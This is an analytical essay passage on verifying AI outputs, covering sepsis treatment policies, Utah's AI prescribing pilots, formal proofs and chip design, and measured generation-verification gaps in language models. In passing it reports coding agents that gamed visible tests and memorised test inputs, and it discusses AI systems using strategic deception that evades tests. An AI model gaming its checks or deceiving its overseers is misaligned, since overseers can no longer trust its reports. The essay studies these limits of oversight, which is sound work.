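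Researchers can estimate the unseen outcomes with a model of how patients respond to treatment, but the model may be wrong. On the scale Gottesman and colleagues used, the doctors' actual treatment scored about 30. A policy under which every patient survived would have scored about 50 if stays were as long as usual, but the model's estimate for the learned policy was 70.

### Why "never treat" can get the best score

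More data would help with the small numbers, but not with unrecorded reasons for treatment. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to patients who look very ill:

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 40 of 80 died (50%) | 12 of 20 died (60%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 died (5%) | 8 of 80 died (10%) |
| Everyone | 41 of 100 died | 20 of 100 died |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups, yet twice as many of the treated patients died. A researcher who knows how ill each patient was can compare patients who were equally ill. But a doctor may have chosen the treatment partly because the patient's skin was grey, which nobody recorded. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistic can show whether the records include every such reason.

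The errors also multiply, because the weight is a product over all the blocks. If an unrecorded factor shifts each probability by 10% in the same direction, the weight of a patient with 13 blocks is wrong by a factor of about 3.5. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) finds that even slight influence from unrecorded factors at every decision can badly bias the score.

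One standard version of the method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above both the doctors and the learned policy. The only patients who matched "never treat" were those whose doctors had seen no need for treatment, so they did well. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) reports the same problem in other sepsis research.

Komorowski and colleagues also supported the AI Clinician by showing that patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations were the most likely to survive, and that mortality rose as the doses moved away from them. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve for their own learned policy, but also for a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. Mortality rises with distance from the never-treat policy because that distance is the dose itself, and sicker patients get higher doses. The other curves looked similar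 mainly because most doses were tiny compared with the largest ones.

The recommendations were unstable. When the team sorted patients into 100 states and repeated the procedure from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments. A doctor who received one of these recommendations could not have known that another run would probably have advised something else.

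The AI Clinician may well be right about fluids, but the records can't establish that. Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies close to what doctors already do, because the data contain enough examples of those. This is sensible, but it means past records are least useful for checking recommendations that doctors would not have thought of themselves.

### Evidence from 2025

Later work has used more data and simpler rules. Kalimouttou and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained a system to decide when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor, and tested it on the records of more than 10,000 other patients. The system recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. When the doctors' decision was similar to the system's, the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high as when it was not (95% confidence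 interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The samples are large enough to rule out chance as the main explanation, and a single decision about when to start a drug is much easier to match than 13 consecutive doses. The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but unrecorded ones could still account for some or all of the effect. The result seems to justify running a trial, but not tripling the use of vasopressin without one.

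Similar caution applies to systems that only warn doctors about sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on alerts from the TREWS system within three hours than when they didn't. The review attributes the difference to acting on the alert. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on quickly, and those patients may have differed from the rest.

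*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI advice across 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The AI tool, built on an OpenAI model, warned clinicians about possible mistakes. Independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. When the clinics later asked patients how they were, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they didn't feel better, a difference that could easily be chance.

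The two results are compatible, because most patients at a primary-care clinic get better whatever the clinician does. But the clearer result measures what other doctors thought of the treatment, and the result for patients is inconclusive.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, then receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The system can choose only from treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the system must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant, breastfeeding or have severe acne.

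Doctors review less as the pilot goes on:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a sample of at least 10% each month, plus any case with a side effect |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the last stage as a weekly sample, but the state's terms specify a monthly one. The system can advance only if it agrees with doctors at least 95% of the time, it causes no serious harm, and the state approves in writing.

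How much would a clean record show? If serious errors occur independently in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 cases without a serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%. After 500 such cases, it could be as high as 0.6%. Showing that fewer than one prescription in 10,000 is seriously wrong would take about 30,000 such cases. In the third stage, suppose the system issues 5,000 prescriptions in a month, and a doctor checks a sample of 500 and finds nothing wrong. Up to about 30 of the 5,000 could still contain a serious error.

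These figures assume that the reviewing doctor recognises every error. If doctors notice only a share d of serious errors, the bound rises to 3/(dn). With d = 0.5, it is 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500. Doctors who see the AI's answer first may also tend to accept it, as radiologists did with wrong suggestions about mammograms. A photograph that makes rosacea look like acne may mislead both the AI and the doctors. Two reviewers help less with such cases than with careless mistakes.

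The same caveat applies to Nolla's own evidence. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, and its medical adviser said in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand. A large number of cases makes the agreement rate precise, but agreement isn't evidence that patients' skin improves more than it would have on another treatment. Patients report their progress in weekly check-ins, which will show how many get better but not how many would have done so without the treatment, since acne often improves by itself.

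Nolla could find out by randomly assigning some patients to a dermatologist. After three months, people who don't know who prescribed each treatment would compare photographs of the patients. Acne suits such a trial unusually well because the results are visible and appear fairly soon.

The short list of drugs probably protects patients more than the reviews do. A programmer can confirm that the system never prescribes isotretinoin by checking that the drug isn't on the list. The worst likely result of a wrong choice is irritated skin or a few months of ineffective treatment. Some of the other safeguards are weaker than they look. For example, the rule against treating pregnant patients works only if patients know they are pregnant and say so.

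Utah's earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, raises a harder problem. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But the Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that patients who keep renewing drugs without being reassessed may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Nobody would report that as an incident, because neither the patient nor the company sees how the patient would have done on a better treatment.

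The state tightened one of Doctronic's conditions, which makes statistical sense. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of drugs needs 250 of its own. Under the old rule, a group might have advanced with only ten prescriptions. Ten cases with no errors are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, while 250 cases with no errors are compatible with a rate as high as 1.2%.

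### Does it matter that nobody can explain the advice?

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that in medicine, evidence of accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also done great harm by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed less drastic operations worked as well.

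Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma reach a similar view for different reasons in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They hold that doctors can be justified in trusting an opaque system if reliable processes support it, such as thorough testing and a good record in use. They add that reliability doesn't settle what a doctor should do with the output.

London's argument is persuasive, but it supports only systems that have passed the right tests. London asks for trials against standard care before hospitals adopt a system, and would limit each system to the tasks it has been validated for. The AI Clinician's score on old records doesn't meet those requirements.

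Explanations can still help when trials are missing. A neural network trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as *less* likely to die than others. This was true in the records, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. London argues that the network was right about deaths under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. That is correct, but testing the predictions on more records would only have confirmed the pattern, whereas a doctor who could read the model's rules would have seen the danger at once.

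Critics also worry that an AI system may become less accurate when the patients change. A lithium tablet is the same in every hospital, but an AI system's accuracy depends on who the patients are and how their doctors usually treat them. Independent testing of Epic's widely used sepsis alert found that it detected 33% of cases and that 12% of its alarms were correct, according to the 2025 review. Without knowing what a system responds to, a hospital can't easily predict which changes will affect its accuracy. The hospital can keep measuring accuracy, which works reasonably well for alerts because doctors soon learn who had sepsis, but measuring it again for treatment advice requires another trial.

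A treatment recommendation can also ignore what the patient values. Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that if AI systems outperform doctors, doctors will have some obligation to follow them, even when neither doctor nor patient can understand the reasons. Such an obligation is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients should take part in decisions about their care. The AI Clinician's reward, for example, counted only survival. But high doses of vasopressors can cut off blood to the fingers and toes, and some patients would accept a slightly higher risk of death to avoid losing them.

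Such a patient needs a reliable estimate of both risks under each treatment, rather than an explanation of the system's reasoning. An opaque system could in principle provide that estimate, so the objection is strongest against a system that gives a single recommendation without showing the trade-off behind it.

In Utah's acne pilot, every prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence, patients keep their right to sue, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm. An injured patient therefore knows whom to hold responsible, even if no one can explain the AI's choice. But in the third stage, the responsible doctor may never see nine in ten of the prescriptions. Blackman, reviewing the debate, finds the case against opaque systems compelling when they act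 autonomously, but not when they merely lack an explanation. By that standard, the pilot becomes harder to defend with each stage it passes, because the doctor has a smaller part in the decision.

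## What separates the outputs that can be checked from those that cannot

A programmer can confirm that Utah's acne system never prescribes isotretinoin, but nobody can confirm that it chose the best drug for a particular patient. The same division exists in mathematics, chip design and code. In the table, a missed error is one that people miss with their usual check.

| Output | Who wrote the specification, and can a person read it? | Certificate or ground truth | When it arrives | One case or all? | Cost of a missed error | What stays unchecked |
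|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Mathematicians; from one line to thousands | A proof that a kernel accepts | Minutes to a day | All | Later results rest on a false theorem | Whether the statement means what people think |
| Written proof | The paper's author; yes | None, only referees' judgement | Often months | All | As above | Steps that referees skip or misread |
| Logic rewrite | Designers of the old circuit; nobody needs to | A solver's proof of equivalence | Before manufacture | All permitted inputs | A faulty chip ($475 million for Intel) | Mistakes in the old circuit, leaks, resistance to faults |
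| Chip layout | The factory, for legality; yes | Rule and timing checks; none for "best" | Before manufacture | "Legal": one layout. "Best": every alternative | A slower or larger chip | How far it is from the best layout |
| Radio circuit | The engineer; yes | Simulation and measurement | After a test chip | All waves at the tested frequencies | Another manufacturing run | Effects on neighbours, variation between chips |
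| Software patch | Users and maintainers; much of it unwritten | Tests, rarely a proof | Minutes, or after release | All inputs | Anything from a crash to a break-in | Untested inputs, ease of later changes |
| Reported flaw | The project's rules; mostly | An input that makes the program fail | Seconds, once the software is set up | One | A maintainer's wasted hours | Whether an attacker could use it |
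| Image reading | Doctors; yes | Biopsy, or a later diagnosis | Weeks, or up to two years | "Cancer": one spot. "No cancer": the whole breast | A cancer found late | Cancers that nobody can see yet |
| Treatment advice | The developer; yes, but it may omit what the patient values | None for one patient; trials for groups | Months to years | One patient, under every alternative | Harm that nobody recognises as an error | How the patient would have done otherwise |

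How hard an output is to produce or understand doesn't predict how well people can check it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is by far the hardest output here to understand, but it is also one of the best checked.

### Four conditions for a good check

To check an output, people need a requirement that they have reason to trust apart from the output. Experts had vetted the one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis before the proof existed. An engineer can accept a proof that a rewritten circuit is equivalent to the old one without reading the old circuit, because she trusts it based on how it was tested and used. That trust can be misplaced, as it was with the Pentium's division table if Shirriff is right that the designers defined it wrongly. People can leave the specification unread during the check, but only if someone has grounds for trusting it that don't come from the AI.

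The evidence also has to support the claim in every case it covers. A flaw report concerns one case, so one failing input is enough to confirm it, but a patch has to work on inputs that no test has tried. In radio circuits, a few measurements settle how a structure responds to every combination of waves at a given frequency, without any certificate, and this works only because the metal responds linearly. A claim about all cases can therefore be checked if either a proof or a well-tested regularity connects the cases people have examined to the rest. Thompson's evolved circuit had neither, and it performed worse in another corner of the same chip.

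Evidence is most useful if it arrives while somebody can still act on it. It may take two years to discover that an all-clear on a mammogram was wrong, yet the MASAI trial gave good evidence for AI-supported screening by testing the procedure on earlier patients. The results help future patients as long as they, their doctors and the software are similar enough to those in the trial. Late evidence can therefore guide a decision that hospitals make thousands of times a week, but it is little help with a decision that comes up only once.

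Finally, the AI must not be able to influence the check in its own favour. Coding agents that could see their tests sometimes wrote code just to pass them. The checker con-leche seems to violate this condition, since Claude wrote it, but a kernel that Claude had not written checked its consistency proof. The false disproof of Collatz, by contrast, passed two kernels by different authors. Separate authorship is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable check. The output and its checker need to be unlikely to go wrong at the same point, even when a capable system is looking for such a point.

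### Differences within each field

Outputs within one field can need quite different checks, so the fields don't rank neatly from mathematics as the most checkable to medicine as the least. Torres notes that the mathematician Terence Tao places the Riemann proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean. A formal proof has more in common with an equivalence proof for a circuit than with a written proof. A chip layout advertised as the best possible resembles treatment advice, because in both cases the alternatives are not available for comparison.

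The same split can occur within a single output. OpenAI's Lean proof on the Navier–Stokes equations establishes the theorem, but a referee still needs to check the argument in the accompanying paper. A patch may come with a proof that no request reads outside its message, yet be so confusing that a maintainer rejects it. In medicine, a neural network's guess at a patient's sex from an image of the retina is easy to check against the records, though no eye doctor can explain it.

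### Why safety is usually harder to check than correctness

An output is correct if it does what the specification requires, and safe if it does no harm in any situation where people might use it. Safety is nearly always a claim about all cases, even when correctness concerns only one. For example, multiplying two factors shows whether they are right, but the safety of the software that found them depends on everything it did on the machines it ran on.

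The specification for safety is also less complete, because someone has to think of each harm in advance. An engineer who checks only a chip's outputs won't notice that an optimiser has removed its protection against attacks that measure its power use. Even if the list of harms were complete, ruling them all out would be hard. If a system could cause harm in 20 independent ways and reviewers were 99% sure of having ruled out each one, they should be only about 82% sure of having ruled out all of them (0.99²⁰).

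People can also change how a system is used after it has been checked. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of an AI tool that only answers questions. Someone asks it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot, and adds a simple loop that keeps running the answers. Each answer may meet its specification, but the loop turns the tool into an agent that nobody has checked. The speaker still wants formal verification as part of a portfolio of safety methods, which seems right.

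Safety can, however, be the easier thing to check when people can state the harm precisely in a sentence, or when a barrier such as a sandbox or a short list of permitted drugs limits what a bad output could do. For example, "never prescribe isotretinoin" is much easier to check than "prescribe the best drug", and "never read outside the message" is easier to state than everything else a server should do.

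### Wei's verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei uses some of the same ideas to predict what AI will learn. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he proposes that the more easily people can verify solutions to a task, the more easily they can train AI to do it. He gives five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
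4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions as better or worse, not only as right or wrong.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1, a problem that AlphaEvolve has worked on. A program can measure a proposed arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. At the other extreme, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits people.

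Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The 2026 results in mathematics fit this prediction well, because a kernel gives a training run a fast and almost noiseless signal. A kernel doesn't rank proofs, but Wei points out that averaging right and wrong answers over many problems gives a continuous score.

He also observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of tests. This explains how AI can become good at tasks whose individual outputs remain hard to check in use. A developer can train a system on old mammograms with known outcomes, where each check takes milliseconds, but a doctor using the system on a new patient has no known outcome to check against.

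The law is about which tasks people can train AI to do, not which outputs are safe. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A user can confirm that her photos load, but not that the site never shows them to strangers. Training an AI only on whether photos load could produce a website that works very well but shows users' photos to strangers.

None of Wei's conditions requires that the AI be unable to influence the check. His fourth, that the check track quality, comes closest, but a test may do that well until training begins to reward outputs that pass it without being good. The coding agent that memorised its test inputs passed perfectly, even though its check was fast, objective and scalable.

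### Wentworth's argument against "checking is easier"

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking an output can be harder than producing it. His example is the task of writing a program that eventually stops. A program that prints "1" will do, but checking whether an arbitrary program stops is impossible in general. People often cite problems in NP, such as factoring, as evidence that checking is easier. Wentworth objects that this is circular, because NP consists of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

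One reply is that a checker doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. If she can't tell whether a program stops, she can ask for a proof that it does, or for another program that obviously stops. In the terms of the first section, her checking has to be sound but need not be complete. Another commenter gives the example of a number with exactly two prime factors. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, but someone who receives only the product may have no practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If she requires the primes as well, she can check it easily.

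Wentworth responds that the hard part is checking claims about all inputs, especially when an adversary is looking for a case the checker will miss. He argues that reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The reply was that nobody would write papers either if errors carried the same penalty, and that delegating work requires only a meaningful chance of catching a cheat.

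One commenter also replied that it is very hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but fairly easy to confirm a correct report of one. The cases in code review mostly support this. Even if nobody can follow the reporter's reasoning, she can show that the flaw exists by using it to attack the system. One AI can therefore help people check another's work. But another commenter objects that fixing every flaw an AI reports doesn't show that none are left. Reports also take time to assess, as Daniel Stenberg found with curl.

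In a 2024 follow-up, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to this question. He expects that most things in his house, from the refrigerator to the desk chair, are worse than they should be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. One reply is that he has changed the claim from "checking is easier than producing" to "checking is easy". The original claim could still be true, because a buyer who misses a refrigerator's faults still couldn't build a better one.

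That reply is correct about refrigerators, but Wentworth has a good answer for AI. If people's survival depends on a system having a property they can't check, being able to check many others hardly helps. His candidates for such a property include the absence of strategic deception. The critics counter that deception takes many forms, some of them detectable, so each test still provides evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the undetected forms resemble the detected ones, and an AI system that understands the tests has reason to use forms unlike those the tests detect.

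Another commenter divides hard-to-check outputs into those that leave a reviewer unsure and those she confidently misjudges. Rejecting whatever she is unsure about protects her only from the first kind. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions about mammograms presumably thought the suggestions were right, and LEDA's developers considered their faulty checker obviously correct.

### What it costs to refuse an output

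Rejecting results one can't judge does the least harm in mathematics, because a theorem can be accepted later. A mathematician who ignored every OpenAI paper without Lean code would set aside about 400 of the 722, some of them presumably correct. Mathematicians can also reduce this loss themselves, since Taylor has published instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model formalise their own results.

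A chip company can reject a rewritten circuit and keep the old one. For OpenAI's multiplier, that would have meant giving up a saving of about 15% in area. Rejecting a new design is harder because there may be no old circuit to keep, and the company can't postpone manufacturing if a solver needs another month to finish.

Software maintainers can usually send a patch back with no worse result than a delay and perhaps a discouraged contributor. But if they send back a fix for a known security flaw, the flaw stays open, so an imperfect fix may be better than none, as long as nobody mistakes it for a complete one.

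In medicine, refusing an AI's output nearly always has a downside too. A Swedish clinic that refused AI support would have gone back to two radiologists, who found fewer cancers in the MASAI trial and needed far more time. A doctor who rejects an AI's advice about a patient in septic shock still has to decide on treatment, even if she decides to withhold a drug, and her decision may have no better evidence behind it than the AI's. The option to refuse therefore answers Wentworth best when doing nothing is safe, and in medicine it often isn't.

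### Is there enough human checking?

Even a simple check takes somebody's time. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human checking, rather than intelligence, will limit what the economy gains from AI. They put the cost of checking a task at

$$c = \frac{w\,t}{S},$$

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long the outcome takes to become known, and S is her experience. A compiler error shows up in milliseconds and a bad venture-capital investment in years, so the second costs vastly more to check. Companies can safely automate a task if AI does it for less than a person's wage and c is below what they are willing to spend on checking.

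This model is risky because AI output grows with computing power while human attention doesn't. Suppose a team reviews all 100 of its patches each week, and AI raises the number to 1,000. If the team still reviews only 100, 900 go unchecked. If 1% of patches are harmful, about nine harmful ones get through every week.

The formula fits some of the cases badly. The outside firms fell far behind in checking Anthropic's flaw reports because people had to set up the software and interpret each crash. By the formula, checking should have taken almost no effort, since t is tiny when a failing input crashes the program in seconds. In breast screening t is long, but one trial can support many later readings, which spreads the effort across them. Experience doesn't always shorten the wait. The radiologists who re-examined mammograms in the Swiss study usually saw nothing abnormal, even in hindsight.

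Catalini and colleagues also expect experience to decline. In their model, people gain experience through routine work or deliberate practice and lose it at a constant rate, so it settles at a level proportional to the total time they spend on both. If routine work falls from 50% of a person's time to 10% while practice stays at 10%, experience eventually drops to a third of its earlier level and checking costs three times as much. They cite research that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence that these workers have fewer chances to learn, but it doesn't yet show that checking has become worse, and the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors lose skill.

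Catalini and colleagues also suggest that experts' wages may rise faster than their experience, which would have the opposite effect. The formula would then make experienced checkers more expensive per task, so a decline in experience would make checking cheaper. The two claims are consistent only if wages rise because experts become scarce, which the simple version of the model leaves out.

Their warning about using AI to check AI also rests on the assumption that a checker with the same blind spots as the producer greatly increases the risk. They represent this with a large penalty that they haven't measured. The worry is reasonable for AI reviewers that give opinions. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a similar concern that automated safety research may share more assumptions than human research does and rely on arguments that people can't follow. But the penalty should be far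 smaller where the AI supplies a certificate, because a small program that people trust can check the certificate.

In this model, any check that a machine can run, such as a unit test, counts as execution rather than checking. Human checking is therefore whatever machines can't yet check, and the important question is how quickly that remainder shrinks. In formal verification it has shrunk a great deal. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) reports that the engineers who proved the operating-system kernel seL4 correct spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. Langley expects language models to take over most of that work. De Moura reports that Lean now ships with a single command that rechecks a proof with all its proof-checking kernels. People still have to read the statement being proved, which is usually much shorter than the proof.

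The set of outputs that cannot be checked is shrinking more slowly where nobody can write down the requirement. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took about 19% longer with AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Today's tools are much better, but somebody still has to decide whether a change belongs in the project.

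The most convincing part of the economic argument is Catalini and colleagues' prediction that companies will pay for expert checking where failures cost them money and skip it where the harm falls on other people. Intel bore the cost of its faulty chips, and the chip industry has since invested heavily in proofs. Much of the world's open-source software depends on maintainers who have little money for checking, while the companies that use it carry most of the risk. Utah's acne pilot forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability, which gives the company a reason to look for errors in the prescriptions that no doctor reviews.

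## Measuring the gap between producing and checking in language models

Wei and Wentworth use mostly examples to argue about whether checking is easier than producing. For language models, researchers can measure the gap between the two. They give a model questions with known answers, have it judge its own attempts, and test whether those judgments help it pick out the correct ones.

### Ten answers to one question

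Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's answers after a checker has filtered them. Write J(f) for the average quality of the answers from a model f. A checker g gives each answer a score û, and a function w turns the score into a weight, for example 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The gap is

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f),$$

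where f[w(û_g)] stands for the same answers after weighting. When g and f are the same model, the gap measures how much the model gains from checking itself.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets six right, for an accuracy of 60%. It then checks its answers and accepts five of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. Five of the six accepted answers are right, or 83%, so the gap is 23 percentage points. If it had accepted three right answers and two wrong ones, 60% of the accepted answers would be right and the gap would be zero, even though the model had rejected half its answers. The gap is positive exactly when the model accepts a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

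Rejecting right answers doesn't count against a checker on this measure, as long as it accepts some. A model that accepted a single right answer and rejected the other nine would reach 100%. The gap therefore reflects soundness but not completeness, as defined in the first section. It also depends on how accurate the original answers were, since a model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one point. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the first example, that is 23 points out of a possible 40, or 58%.

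### Early results, and models that already check themselves

Song and colleagues tested base models, the newest from 2024, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. On mathematics problems, the medium-sized and large models usually improved when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, but the smallest did not. The absolute gap showed no steady trend with the computing power used in training, but the relative gap grew steadily with the logarithm of that computing power for some ways of asking for the verdict.

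There was almost no gap on trivia questions. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of them correctly, but filtering changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The sudoku results are more surprising. Anyone can check a finished 4-by-4 grid by going through its rows, columns and boxes, yet only the largest models benefited from checking their answers. Qwen-2's 72-billion-parameter model rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the smaller versions did not improve. A particular model may be unable to carry out a check reliably, even if complexity theory shows that the check needs few steps.

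The team also had models check one another. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose by 25 points when Qwen-2's largest model checked the smallest one's answers, but fell by 4 when the smallest checked the largest one's. Scalable oversight needs something like the second arrangement to work.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) later tested 37 models on nine benchmarks with essentially the same measure. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model of another family check them. Newer reasoning models, such as Qwen3 and those from DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from checking themselves, although by the earlier trend they should have gained more than older models.

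One likely reason is that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A second round of checking would then find few remaining errors. On its own, a gap near zero can therefore mean either that a model can't check its answers or that it has already checked them.

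### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025; later published at ICLR 2026) separated the effects of the problem, the model producing the answer and the model checking it. The study tested 15 models on 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 natural-language reasoning questions from 12 benchmarks. Each model produced answers and checked those of the others.

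Wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to catch. As a checker, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difficulty of the problems doesn't explain the difference. In the examples the team examined, weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong ones made one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

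A stronger producer still gives better answers overall, but checking improves them less. Suppose the producer is right 90% of the time and the checker accepts every right answer. Catching 17% of the errors raises accuracy among accepted answers only to 91.6%, whereas catching 68% would raise it to 96.6%.

On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also steadily better at checking. On hard mathematics problems, checking scores levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o was hardly more useful than a model with 7 billion parameters for checking answers from strong models. These models are all old, and current ones would catch many of the errors that GPT-4o missed. But current models also have to check each other's answers, and the study gives no reason to expect that to be easier.

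### Recognising a fact without recalling it

People can often recognise a name that they couldn't have recalled. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studies this gap between recognition and recall in language models. It distinguishes the gap from a computational one, found in problems like factoring, where an answer is easier to check than to find, and from an aesthetic one, where a model ranks writing it couldn't match above its own.

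Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, they also lost the ability to produce facts much faster than the ability to verify them. After the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked, but still confirmed both the old answer and the new one.

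The results were similar for real facts. When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 was right half the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores that someone else proposed and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, a model asked about both proposals accepts only the right one 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

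This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding of no gap on trivia because the two experiments tested different things. Song and colleagues had each model check its own answers, whereas the basketball scores came from outside the model. A model that answers wrongly because it learned a wrong fact will probably also accept that answer when it checks. Davidson and colleagues also found that smaller versions of frontier models kept the ability to accept true statements better than the ability to reject false ones, which is a drawback if they are used as cheap checkers.

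### Does a second model help?

If a model's errors survive its own checks, an obvious remedy is to ask a different model. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a very cheap way of doing this. A second model reads the first one's answer without writing anything, and the program records the probability p_v that it gives to each of the T tokens y₁ to y_T in the answer, given the question x and the tokens so far. These combine into a single number, the perplexity:

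$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right).$$

If the second model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 to the two tokens of an answer, the perplexity is 10. A high perplexity means that the second model assigned the answer's tokens low probabilities on average.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this number separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. The first model's own uncertainty scored 0.59, because a model that is confidently wrong shows little uncertainty. A second model of the same size but from another family could work well, and a larger difference in ability didn't reliably help. The advantage was smaller on school mathematics, and on trivia the first model's own uncertainty sometimes did better. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

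The method can't catch an error that both models make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same, and also that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers. But when models act as judges, using models from different developers may not help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider.

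Shared errors greatly reduce the value of a unanimous verdict. If three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, all three accept only 0.1% of them. But if 5% of wrong answers are of a kind that every judge accepts, at least fifty times as many get through, and adding more judges cannot reduce the share below 5%.

Even a judge of a different design may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with systems built specifically to grade work, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such system. Some of these may not be real errors, since the human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. Lu and colleagues found that a second model is still better than none, but its agreement is weaker evidence than a second person's usually is.

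### What an imperfect checker is worth

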